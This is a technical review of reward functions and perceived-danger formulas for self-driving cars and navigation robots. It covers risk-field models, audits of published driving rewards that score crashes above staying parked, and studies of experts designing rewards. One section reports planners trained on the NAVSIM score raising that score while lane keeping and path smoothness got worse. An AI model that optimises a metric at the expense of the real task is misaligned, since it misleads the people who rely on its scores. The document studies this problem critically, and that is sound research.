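Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Which parts of the road guide obstacle avoidance?*, put eight people in a driving simulator at a constant 25 m/s. In each of 308 trials per person, an obstacle suddenly appeared at one of 77 positions, and the driver called out a number for how much steering seemed necessary. Most of the obstacles lay outside the car's path, but all eight drivers responded to some that the car would not have hit even without steering.

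The drivers' responses weakened in a regular way as obstacles got further away. For obstacles further to the side, a bell curve fitted the responses with an average R² of 0.77 for the numbers drivers called out and 0.69 for how far they turned the wheel. For obstacles further ahead, a power law gave 0.86 and 0.98. Each curve was fitted to only seven or eleven points from a single driver, with each point averaged over four repetitions. The drivers also differed considerably. One used numbers from 0 to 4 and another from 0 to 100, and some responded to a much wider stretch of road than others.

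In *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model* (2020), the same researchers turned these measurements into a formula, the driver's risk field. At a point that lies a distance s along the car's predicted path and a distance y to the side of it, the field is:

a × e^(−y²/2σ²), with a = p(s − vt)² and σ = (m + k|δ|)s + c

The car's speed is v and its steering angle is δ. The preview time t sets how far ahead the field reaches, and p, m, k and c are constants. The perceived danger is the field at each point multiplied by the severity of hitting whatever is there, summed over all points.

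The team later used p = 0.04, t = 3 s, m = 0.0055 and c = 0.75 m on a test track. With these values, a car driving straight at 10 m/s has a field of 16 at 10 m ahead, 4 at 20 m and 0 at 30 m. The field is 2.8 at 10 m ahead and 1.5 m to the side. At 15 m/s, the value 10 m straight ahead rises from 16 to 49, so with a 50% increase in speed, the same obstacle counts as about three times as dangerous.

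Kolekar and colleagues connected the formula to a simulated driver that steers or slows down only when the danger exceeds a threshold. It followed the same trends as human drivers in seven situations from earlier studies. For example, it slowed down in tight curves, kept away from parked cars and left a nearly constant time gap to the car in front. They took most of the constants from a single 25-year-old volunteer and compared only trends, not exact speeds or paths. However, they used few of the situations to set the constants, and one short formula covered all seven.

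The model failed where the danger is not a visible object. After overtaking, the simulated driver did not return properly to its own lane, because the model assigns no cost to an empty oncoming lane. It would also speed up at intersections, because they are wide areas of free road. Kolekar and colleagues suggest adding costs for intersections, red lights and pedestrian crossings. This would work, but it starts the endless list of exceptions that McCarthy described.

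Kolekar, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021), in *A risk field-based metric correlates with driver's perceived risk*, tested the formula in a real car on a test track. Eight professional test drivers from Nissan each rode through 12 laps of automated driving. They could comment on anything that felt risky and take over the controls at any time. The researchers grouped sections of the track by the highest danger the formula calculated there, then measured how often drivers complained or took over in each group. A smooth curve fitted to these proportions had an R² of 0.98 for bends and 0.59 for passing a parked car.

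At the two intersections, several drivers complained or took over even though the formula gave a low value. The researchers call this result inconclusive because no high values occurred there, but it fits the weakness they had already found in simulation. The figure of 0.98 comes from fitting a curve with four adjustable numbers to 14 averages, so it shows that complaints become more common as the formula's value rises, but is weak evidence of whether a particular driver will complain in a particular bend.

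All eight participants were men who tested cars for a living, and ordinary passengers may be more easily frightened. The study also left out discomfort from acceleration. A car could keep far from every obstacle and still make its passengers uncomfortable by braking and accelerating abruptly.

### Average ratings and individual ratings

He and colleagues compared four formulas on their own merging events and on the obstacle data from Kolekar's simulator. They adjusted each formula's constants separately for each dataset. The third formula in the table estimates the energy of a possible crash and multiplies it by the crash's probability. The error is the typical distance between a formula's prediction and a single rating, on a scale from 0 to 10.

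| Formula | Merging: R² for averages | Merging: error for single ratings | Obstacles: R² for averages | Obstacles: error for single ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of velocity needed | 0.90 | 2.25 | 0.90 | 2.27 |
| Gap and braking | 0.90 | 2.18 | 0.38 | 3.20 |
| Energy and probability of a crash | 0.90 | 2.76 | 0.50 | 3.34 |
| Driver's risk field | 0.67 | 2.58 | 0.90 | 2.17 |

Several of these hand-written formulas predict average ratings very well. This is strong evidence that a formula for perceived danger exists, at least for the average person in a familiar kind of scene.

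They are much worse at predicting one person's rating. An error of 2.2 points is large on a scale of 10. If ratings were spread evenly over the scale, always guessing 5 would give an error of 2.9. He and colleagues had also stretched each participant's ratings to fill the whole scale, so the errors remain even after correcting for people who use only low or only high numbers.

The two formulas that researchers had fitted directly to ratings each did well on the kind of event they were fitted to and worse on the other. The formula based on gap and braking failed on the obstacles because it only accounts for what is directly in front. It registered any danger in just 9% of the cases that people had rated.

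Refitting hides part of this problem. The preview time in the driver's risk field should describe how far ahead people look. The best value was 1.2 seconds for the merging events and 8.1 seconds for the obstacles, or 30 m and about 200 m at 25 m/s. Drivers may well look further ahead around obstacles, but a sevenfold difference suggests that the constant mainly compensates for factors missing from the formula. A designer who used the merging value on a road full of obstacles would have no warning that it was wrong.

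A reward based on average discomfort may be good enough if the aim is to disturb people as little as possible overall, but it underestimates the discomfort of the most nervous person in the corridor. A designer could protect that person by increasing the penalty for everyone, but this would make the robot slower.

### Danger over time

A single rating for an encounter doesn't show how the feeling rose and fell, but continuous ratings are difficult to collect. Participants in the merging experiment could press a sensor on the steering wheel to show how much danger they felt, but they pressed it in much the same pattern whatever happened on the road. He and colleagues therefore decided not to test their formula against those signals.

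Researchers can also track people's feelings through physical reactions, without asking questions. In the 2000s, the engineers Dana Kulić and Elizabeth Croft developed a danger index for robot arms that multiplies factors for distance, speed and inertia. They also studied people's responses to moving arms using signals such as heart rate. More recent evidence from driving shows that such signals are hard to interpret. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) compared perceived danger with the pupil sizes and heart rates of 25 people in a simulator. Pupils widened about 0.4 seconds before the estimated danger rose, and heart rate followed about 2.5 seconds after it. But across nine events, neither the size of the pupil response nor the peak heart rate was reliably related to how dangerous the event felt.

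The main part of that study, far larger than the others, was an online experiment in which 2,164 people watched short video clips of 105 motorway events and gave 141,628 ratings. The researchers then estimated how perceived danger changed from moment to moment. They assumed that each scripted manoeuvre, such as a car starting to brake, produces a bump in perceived danger that rises quickly and fades slowly, and they chose the heights of the bumps to match the ratings.

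The researchers checked this method on nine simulator events with continuous ratings, and the typical error was 0.29 points out of 10. But they had taken the general shape of the bumps from other continuous ratings in the same simulator study. If people there also pressed in a habitual pattern, the method could have reproduced the habit along with the feeling.

These estimates are relevant to whether people judge an encounter by its worst moment or as a whole. Two clips had nearly the same peak danger, 5.4 and 5.1. In the first, the car followed another closely throughout, and the average danger was also 5.4. In the second, the car in front braked suddenly, and the average was only 2.8. The researchers cite older psychology research which found that people looking back on an experience give extra weight to striking moments and too little to how long it lasted. That would favour penalising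 the peak danger over summing the danger at every step. The motorway ratings can't show which way people judge, because the instructions told them to rate the most dangerous moment of each clip.

### A learned model on the same events

The 105 motorway events also allow a direct comparison between formulas and learning. He and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the estimated danger from the movements of the cars. They adjusted two hand-written formulas, the driver's risk field and their own formula from 2023, to the same training events. On events that none of the three had met before, the typical errors were:

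- 0.51 points for the neural network
- 1.62 for the formula based on the change of velocity needed
- 2.12 for the driver's risk field

The network's error was less than a third of the better formula's. Between 200 and 300 people rated each event, and all three models had to predict one curve for the whole group, so this result does not show that the network could predict individual people's ratings.

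Part of the advantage may come from the network's inputs rather than from learning. The network received five-second averages as well as current positions and speeds, and one of its inputs came from the 2023 formula. The estimated danger fades slowly by construction, while the formulas respond to the present situation, and their output often dropped or jumped too abruptly. Adding a slow decay to either formula would probably improve it, but nobody has yet tested how much of the gap this would close.

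The network also weighted the same inputs differently at different times. While danger was rising, it relied more on signs of an approaching conflict, such as closing speed and the braking needed to avoid a crash. At a medium level of danger, these signs accounted for 58% of the network's prediction when danger was rising and 43% when it was steady. As danger fell, spacing and the car's own speed became more important again. If people's feelings work the same way, a weighted sum with fixed weights will be wrong for part of each encounter. A designer could make the weights depend on whether danger is rising, but would first have to recognize that this matters.

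A learned model still needs local measurements. When the researchers left one of the four types of traffic situation out of the training data, the network's median error on that type was still low, between 0.42 and 0.55. But for cars that merged and then braked, its predictions were off by almost a full point on average at a given level of danger. Adding ten events of the missing type reduced that gap to about 0.1. Each event had ratings from at least 200 people, so even this small addition required at least 2,000 ratings.

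## Published driving formulas checked against human judgement

Studies of comfort and danger usually test one part of a reward at a time. Researchers can also test a whole formula without training an agent. They pick two trips, one of which any sensible person would prefer, and check whether that trip has the higher return under the formula.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, made comparison with human judgement one of eight sanity checks for reward functions. They applied the checks to 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and examined 10 of them closely. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward, its discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run, so Knox and colleagues had to contact the researchers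 behind the other nine.

### A crash or a parked car

The simplest check compares a car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nobody would choose the crash. Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and the crash had the higher return in seven. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where crashes matter less.

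The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, can score a crash above staying parked. It adds 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 if the car ends up entirely in the opposite lane and 0.00002 for total damage in a collision. On a 1 km route, a car that accelerates to 60 km/h and crashes at the halfway point, entirely in the opposite lane, has a return of 500 + 3 − 2 = 501, while a parked car has 0. The damage penalty would have to be about 25 million times larger to reverse the order.

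The table shows this reward, one for driving round a roundabout, and the only two that passed the check: one for crossing an intersection and one for LeTS-Drive, a system that drives slowly through crowds.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

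The two reward functions that passed don't reward speed or distance during the drive. In the seven that failed, the rewards for driving half the route outweigh any penalty for the crash. These returns omit discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Discounting would not make the CARLA reward pass, because it shrinks the final penalty more than the earlier rewards for progress.

### The break-even crash rate

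A formula can rank the parked car above a certain crash and still favour very dangerous driving. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated how often a car could crash before driving became no better than staying parked. Let p be the share of trips that arrive safely, and suppose that all the others crash halfway. Driving and parking are equally good when

parked = p × arrival + (1 − p) × crash

which gives

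p = (parked − crash) / (arrival − crash)

For the intersection reward, p is (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1), or 0.835. Crossing therefore has a higher return than waiting unless the car crashes on more than about one crossing in six. For LeTS-Drive, p is 0.962, or one crash in 26 trips. (The preprint gives the return of that crash as −515.71, but this must be a slip, since both the reward formula and the published value of p lead to −2,342.)

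To compare these figures with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted them into distances. For every crash there are p / (1 − p) safe trips, and the crashing car covers half the route, so the distance per crash is

(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route

Driving scores better than staying parked once a car averages more than 0.11 km between crashes under the intersection reward, where the route is about 20 m long, and 1.02 km under the LeTS-Drive reward, where it is about 40 m. For comparison, the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17 was multiplied by 37, an estimate of the effect of being over the legal alcohol limit. Drivers with that crash rate would still travel about 2,000 times as far between crashes as the LeTS-Drive figure. Under all nine rewards, a car that crashed as often as these drivers would score better by driving than by staying parked.

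The comparison is rough because human drivers cover many kilometres of empty road and their statistics include only crashes reported to the police, while the two routes consist almost entirely of an intersection or a crowd. A fairer comparison would narrow the 2,000-fold gap but is unlikely to close it.

The result also depends on settings that seem unrelated to safety, such as the time limit. The waiting car at the intersection has a return of −1 because it loses 0.01 at every step until the 20-second limit. The same paper used a 60-second limit in scenarios with blocked views. With that limit, waiting would have a return of −3, and if nothing else changed, the break-even crash rate would rise from one crossing in six to about one in three.

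Designers had a reason to keep collision penalties small, since an untrained car crashes constantly and may learn never to move if the penalty is large. Some of these formulas may therefore misrepresent what their designers wanted, because they were also meant to be easy to learn from. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its proper value.

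### The same test on a robot from 2026

The reward that Van Der Meer and colleagues published in 2026 gives a robot 1 for arriving and −0.5 for hitting a person. Suppose that the robot arrives with probability q and otherwise hits somebody, and that staying put earns 0. Leaving out discounting and all other terms, setting off is better when

q − 0.5 × (1 − q) > 0

which means when q is above one third. By this measure, a robot that hits a person on six trips out of ten should still set off. The H2INT reward, with 10 for arrival and −20 for a collision, puts the threshold at two thirds.

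The other terms change the threshold but don't make it strict. The threshold falls to 21% if the progress term adds 0.03 per metre on a 10 m trip and collisions happen halfway. It rises to 56% if the robot instead uses the discount from *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, prefers a speed of one metre per second and takes 18 seconds, which is roughly the average in Van Der Meer and colleagues' tests.

It also matters whether a collision ends the run. Van Der Meer and colleagues count a run with a collision as a failure in their tests, but they do not state that a collision ends a run in training. If the robot could carry on after a brief collision, it would earn 0.5 by hitting somebody and then arriving, so going would earn more than staying put even if a collision were certain.

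The trained robot's collision rate was far below any of these thresholds. In simulated tests with up to ten people, its three versions hit a person in 0.0% to 0.3% of runs. It had learned from an existing planner before it received any reward, and the laser scan limited its actions. During training, the simulated pedestrians could not see the robot, so it had to do all the avoiding. The limit on actions probably does not explain the low rate, since a plain network without that limit hit people in only 0.2% of runs.

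The formula partly explains this. The expression above simplifies to 1.5q − 0.5, which increases with q, so among policies that set off, the best is the one that arrives most often, whatever the size of the collision penalty. The threshold matters only when the robot has no safe way through and must either risk a collision or wait. The test reliably shows how a formula ranks two given policies, but not which policies a robot will discover in training or how often it will have to choose between risking a collision and waiting.

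### Hints, gaps and tuning by hand

Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, because they rewarded a style of driving instead of its results. The rewards encouraged cars to stay in the middle of the lane, to overtake, to avoid changing lanes or to steer straight. Each is usually sensible but sometimes wrong. For example, a car that loses reward for changing lanes has less reason to move away from an erratic pedestrian.

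Eight of the 13 papers were examined closely. None of the eight separated the hints from the task itself or discussed a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The racing paper acknowledged that its cars did not take the best path around the track, partly because the reward kept them in the middle.

Identifying shaping takes some judgement. One of the 19 papers rewarded cars for keeping to the right-hand lane when it was free. Some US states require this by law, so whether the term is part of the task or a hint depends on the state.

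In the journal version of their paper, Knox and colleagues (2023) also checked for omissions. They assumed that a complete driving reward covers progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on the outside world. By their own judgement, all 10 rewards lacked at least one of these. A formula can also make the opposite mistake and count the same damage twice, for example by penalising both a collision and the resulting repair costs.

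Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a sum of several terms, trained a car, watched what it did and adjusted the terms or weights until they were satisfied. This probably removes the most obvious faults, and Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. But a reward tuned this way may suit only the learning algorithm, simulator and training time the designer used. Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of designing rewards by trial and error, but later experiments with reward designers have examined them.

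### A taxi that stops halfway

Knox and colleagues also tried to write parts of a better driving reward. For progress, they considered rewarding the car at each step with the share of the route it had just covered, which adds up to 1 over a complete trip. This reward gives the same average return, 0.5, to a taxi that always stops halfway and to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would certainly prefer the taxi that cancels, since a passenger left halfway may be far from both home and the destination.

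A different formula could break the tie. Suppose that being left halfway is worth −0.2 to the passenger, compared with 0 for staying at home and 1 for arriving. The designer can give every point on the route such a value and reward the car for the change in value at each step. The rewards then add up to −0.2 over the first half and 1.2 over the second. The taxi that stops halfway averages −0.2, and the one that cancels half its trips still averages 0.5.

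It is hard to know that the value is −0.2. If the destination is a pharmacy, the value depends on whether the passenger needs urgent medicine or a snack. A cleverer formula would not supply this information, but Knox and colleagues suggest that passengers could choose to tell the car when a trip is important. The problem arises only if progress is part of the task. If progress were only a hint in potential-based form, its term would cancel out over the trip and could not make the two taxis equal.

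Passenger experience was harder to define. Braking later than a passenger would like may briefly frighten them even though the car stops safely. A survey after each ride could record this, but people do not always report their feelings accurately, and constant questions could annoy them. Whether they use the service again might be better evidence, but it comes days later and does not identify the frightening moment, so it would be hard to turn into a reward for each step.

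The parts of a reward function also come in different units. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and there is no obvious way to add these to metres of progress or a moment of fear. Addition may even be the wrong operation. If success means arriving without a collision, the car has to do both, and doing better on one cannot make up for failing at the other.

Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money, based on what people would pay for it. The reward would then be the change in expected profit for everyone affected, including people outside the car. Official figures already exist for the risk of death, such as the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million for a statistical life. A manoeuvre that adds a one in 100 million chance of killing somebody would therefore cost 11.6 cents, which a designer could compare with the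 value of the time it saves.

They knew of nobody who had trained a self-driving car this way. Its advantage is that it would replace some guessed weights with published figures where those exist. But fear has no official price, and finding out what people would pay to avoid a fright would again mean asking them.

### Driving rewards in 2024

Three years after the preprint, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found many of the same problems in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving*. Most of the papers they reviewed simply added up their reward terms, and nine left out comfort. Others set weights by hand, with little to guide the choice. None of the rewards changed with the driving context, such as the weather or the type of road.

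At least seven of the 19 papers appear in both the review and the audit, so the review is only partly independent evidence. But it includes papers from 2022 and 2023, which suggests that the problems had persisted.

Abouelazm and colleagues also looked for industry standards that could define the reward terms, but found none suitable. The existing comfort standard concerns vibrations that affect a passenger's spine, and depends on the passenger's age and height. The only general method they found for validating a driving reward was the set of checks by Knox and colleagues, which a person has to carry out by hand. They doubt that anyone can manually confirm that a formula never encourages bad driving in such a complex setting, and suggest that software that generates dangerous traffic situations could be a first step towards automatic checks.

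### Driving scores and human raters

More recent work tests formulas on thousands of real traffic scenes. Much of it concerns NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second driving plans using recorded traffic. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, give its original formula as:

score = collision × road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each part of the score is a mark from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The collision mark is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a fixed object. Several teams now use this score as a reward in training, so it is a hand-crafted reward as well as a test.

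The collision mark multiplies everything else, so a plan that causes a crash with another car scores 0, however much progress it makes. A stationary car that gets full marks for everything except progress scores 7/12, or 0.58. NAVSIM therefore passes the check that seven of the nine earlier rewards failed. It does much worse on the break-even test. If a moving plan scores 1 whenever it avoids a crash, its average score is higher than the stationary car's unless the chance of a crash within those four seconds exceeds 42%.

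An extended version of the score adds marks for lane keeping, traffic lights and driving in the right direction, among others. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that trained human drivers averaged only 0.90 on it in one set of scenes. The drivers lost marks mainly for progress and lane keeping. The lane-keeping mark drops to 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from the middle of its lane for over two seconds, even if the driver is making room for a stopped vehicle.

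Song and colleagues then compared the score with human choices on 1,166 pairs of plans, each containing the path a human driver had taken and a computer-generated alternative. The score matched the human choice in 41.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, matched it in 76.0% after training on similar pairs.

Neither figure describes ordinary driving, because Song and colleagues chose pairs in which they expected the score to fail. The paper's main author was the only annotator. In 503 pairs, the human driver had made less progress than the alternative and both plans had full marks for everything else, so the score always favoured the alternative. The annotator chose the alternative in 199 of them (40%).

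The trained model's result is also less impressive than it looks, because recognising the human driver's path and always choosing it would have done slightly better. The annotator chose that path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, or 78%. Much of the training data rested on the assumption that the human path was better, so the model may have partly learned to recognise human driving.

For *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected more judgements by asking annotators whether human driving was reasonable in the circumstances, which gave labels for 33,577 two-second windows. They then measured how often a score ranks a randomly chosen reasonable window above a randomly chosen unreasonable one. The extended NAVSIM score did so 57.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

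Their own system, DriveJudge, reached 78.9% using the same kinds of rules. A vision-language model rates how relevant each rule is to the scene, and the formula then averages the marks, leaving out the irrelevant ones. For example, it can leave out lane keeping while the car steers around an obstacle. General-purpose models that evaluated the driving without these rules scored 56.6% and 48.6%, no better than the formula. The rules therefore seem useful, and the fixed formula mostly lacked a way to tell when each one applies. However, Sun and colleagues, like Song and colleagues, had selected scenes where human driving scored badly, and they trained DriveJudge on the same kind of labels.

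Simple formulas can do much better when the choice is easier. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) asked people to choose between two paths on a static view from above. A strict ranking by trajectory score, then final distance to the target, then path length matched 124 of 146 votes, or 84.9%. Always choosing the shorter path matched 38.0%. With so few votes, the ranking's true rate could easily be several points higher or lower, and its agreement with voters varied between scenes.

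People also sometimes disagree with one another. Chang and colleagues tested their rulebook on 92 scenarios from an earlier dataset, in which a typical annotator agreed with the group's overall preference about 84% of the time. A formula that always matched the group's preference would therefore still fail to match a typical annotator's about 16% of the time. Separate rulebooks for different scenarios matched the group better than a single rulebook did, which again suggests that context matters.

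### Raters who follow a formula

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, released 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a falling scooter. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue that the NAVSIM score is impractical for these situations because it needs the positions and future paths of everything nearby, which are hard to determine for a flock of birds. The score also penalises leaving the road, even when that is the best way to avoid an accident.

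Waymo's trained raters instead score three possible paths from 0 to 10. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, the law or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Raters can deduct more if a path has several faults. So these human judgements already contain a hand-written formula with weights of 2 and 1. But unlike the NAVSIM formula, the raters can recognise whether braking was necessary or a reaction came too late.

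A planner then gets the score of the rated path it follows, provided that it stays close enough. At 11 m/s or more, it may be up to 1 m to the side and 4 m ahead or behind after three seconds, with wider limits after five. Outside those limits its score falls quickly:

score = rating × 0.1^(e − 1)

Here e is the error divided by the limit, in whichever direction is worse. A planner that is 1.2 m to the side of a path rated 10 scores 6.3 at the three-second mark. Xu and colleagues calculate this score for all three paths, take the highest, average over the two times and raise any final score below 4 to 4.

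Because of that minimum, a planner that turns right when every rated path turns left gets a 4, the same score as one that takes a reasonable path no rater saw. If a team used this score as a reward, the worst possible mistake would earn only 6 points less than perfect driving.

Xu and colleagues compare their raters' scores with a measure simpler than a rule-based score, the average distance between a planner's path and the one the car actually drove. Across 19 submitted planners, the ratings were only loosely related to this distance, and some planners that stayed close to the recorded path still got poor ratings. Xu and colleagues do not report how often a rule-based score agrees with their raters.

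### Training on the score

Zhu and colleagues studied what happens when teams optimise the NAVSIM score. The original version of the score does not measure whether a car drives in the right direction. To confirm this, they built 42 pairs of plans that were nearly identical in every scored respect, but one plan in each pair drove against the traffic direction, for 8.8 m on average. The scores within each pair differed by about 0.00002 on average.

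This shows that the formula gives a planner no reason to avoid driving the wrong way, but not that a trained planner will drive the wrong way. Zhu and colleagues therefore compared seven planners before and after changes, mostly reinforcement learning, that were meant to raise their scores. The original score rose for all seven, although one increase was too small to be reliable. Lane keeping, which that score also ignores, got worse for six.

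The smaller version of the ReCogDrive planner improved its score from 0.863 to 0.905, but its lane-keeping mark fell from 0.860 to 0.802, its direction mark fell from 0.980 to 0.967, and its planned path became much more jagged. NoRD, another planner trained with the same kind of reward, improved on all three of these measures. It started from a much lower score, so better driving may have been the easiest way to raise it.

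Even a term in the formula can have little effect. In the NAVSIM tests, only 0.14% of plans failed the comfort check, so the score rarely distinguished a smooth ride from a rough one. On another benchmark, reinforcement learning raised a planner's overall score while the planner's sharpest changes in acceleration became more abrupt. In the tests where other traffic did not react to the car, the pass-or-fail comfort mark showed no reliable change.

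The software that turns a plan into movement can also hide differences between plans. Zhu and colleagues smoothed one planner's jagged paths, removing at least 70% of the variation in heading, and the average score changed by less than 0.01. The simulated controller may have evened out the difference before scoring, or the scoring may have ignored it, but the test does not show how much each contributed. In tests where the car replanned every half second, some gains from optimisation turned into losses when they changed how the simulator carried out the plans but kept the same scoring formula.

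## Studies of experts writing rewards

All eight teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had tuned their driving rewards by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) examined how this practice affects rewards in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They trained agents on thousands of candidate rewards and watched 30 people try to write a good one. They also surveyed 24 practitioners, and 22 had used trial and error for their most recent reward. Most had judged the reward by watching the trained agent, and only two had scored example trajectories.

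### A grid with food and water

The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls. The agent has 200 steps, and the task metric is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. After drinking, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. A good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back to the water.

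The reward is a list of four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The list [0, 0, 1, 1] matches the task metric exactly, so a short, correct reward exists. Other lists can produce the same behaviour and may be easier to learn from, for example because they penalise hunger.

Booth and colleagues let each number take one of nine values from −1 to 1. They removed some reward functions that plainly favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each using Q-learning, a simple algorithm, and ranked the reward functions by how long the agents avoided hunger during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked them again.

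They used Kendall's tau to compare two rankings. This is roughly the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

| Setting changed | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 0.11 |

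A tau of 0.07 means the rankings agree on about 53 or 54% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. In the most extreme case, agents trained with the rewards [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] spent about 94,000 of 400,000 steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when it was 0.99. Booth and colleagues confirmed this gap in 1,000 further runs.

The low correlations for the discount factor are not very surprising. At 0.5, a meal ten steps away is worth a thousandth of a meal now, so changing the discount factor can alter which policy is best. The 0.11 in the last row is more informative because the learning rate affects only how the agent learns. Some of the disagreement must still be noise, since candidates that perform about equally well will swap ranks by chance when each has only ten runs.

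The choice of algorithm also mattered. For 107 rewards that people wrote during the study, the correlations between four algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Designers of crowd-navigation robots have reused the same 0.2 m discomfort threshold in successive papers since 2016, and a reward that suited the first algorithm may be a poor fit for the latest.

### Thirty experts with an hour each

The 30 participants came from four American research universities. All had done research on or with reinforcement learning or had passed an in-depth course on it. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were undergraduates, so "expert" overstates the experience of some of them. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could train agents during that time. The first 12 struggled with a 6×6 grid, so the other 18 got a 4×4 grid.

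Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward directly, so bad luck in training could not affect the result. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward whose best policy did not perform the task, although they knew that the corners would vary.

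The study's other headline figure, that 68% of experts overfitted their reward, is weaker evidence. Overfitting here means tuning a reward to one algorithm or group of settings at the expense of others. The figure represents 15 of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. They counted as overfitting if a reward they had discarded beat their final one by 20,000 steps without hunger, out of a million, under any of three standard algorithms, so somebody who had tried four rewards had nine chances to meet the criterion. Some differences were far larger than this threshold, however. One participant discarded a reward that gave 138,092 steps without hunger under one algorithm and submitted another that gave 1,031.

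All but one of the participants added hints to the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the simple reward [0, 0, 1, 1] without them.

### Scoring moments instead of sums

Participants thought aloud as they worked, and 83% of them at some point set reward values by judging how good or bad each state was. One gave −1 to the worst state and 1 to the best, and said of an intermediate state, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value." Only about 30% mentioned that rewards add up or that the agent might visit some states more often than others.

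Another participant reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty (a reward of 1), worst to be both (−1), and better to be only hungry (0.3) than only thirsty (−0.35). These values are reasonable if each moment is judged on its own.

To see what an agent makes of it, suppose that the food is five steps from the water and that thirst always returns after ten steps, its average in the real task. The agent walks to the food for five steps, eats for five, walks back hungry and thirsty for five, and drinks. Without discounting, the 16 steps add up as follows:

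| Behaviour | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch food and return | 6 × 0.3 + 5 × 1 + 5 × (−1) | 1.8 |
| Stay at the water and keep drinking | 16 × 0.3 | 4.8 |

The agent stays at the water and never eats. The mistake is the reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, a state the agent can stay in indefinitely. If that reward is *b*, fetching food earns 6*b* and staying earns 16*b*, so fetching food earns more only if *b* is negative.

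One participant saw this and remarked that a positive reward for that state was "not the way to go", yet their own reward was [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. In the simplified example, this reward works when the food is three steps away, because a round trip earns 8.85 and staying for the same 14 steps earns 7. It fails when the food is five steps away, because the round trip earns 7.75 and staying earns 8, but a designer who tested only the first layout would have no reason to suspect a problem.

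Robot reward functions can have the same flaw of rewarding a state that the robot can prolong. For example, the yielding reward let a robot gain 0.04 per step by standing in front of somebody.

Booth and colleagues note that non-experts make the same mistake when they train agents by giving feedback. They recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as an adjustable aid to learning. Doing so would at least have kept [0, 0, 1, 1] as a standard for checking the other lists.

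### A score for agreement with a person

If designers are bad at adding up rewards in their heads, software can do the adding for them. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's. The person compares pairs of trajectories, or of gambles between them, and the software compares their returns. The score is a form of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

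(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

The reward that Van Der Meer and colleagues published for a robot among pedestrians is a convenient test case. Suppose each trip is 10 m long, progress earns 0.03 per metre and a collision ends the run. The table lists five options, ordered from best to worst as a sensible person might rank them, with their undiscounted returns.

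| Option | Return |
|---|---|
| Arrive, staying at least 60 cm from everyone | 1.30 |
| Arrive, passing somebody at 25 cm | 1.30 |
| Stay put | 0 |
| Even chance of arriving as in the first row or hitting a person halfway | 0.475 |
| Hit a person halfway | −0.35 |

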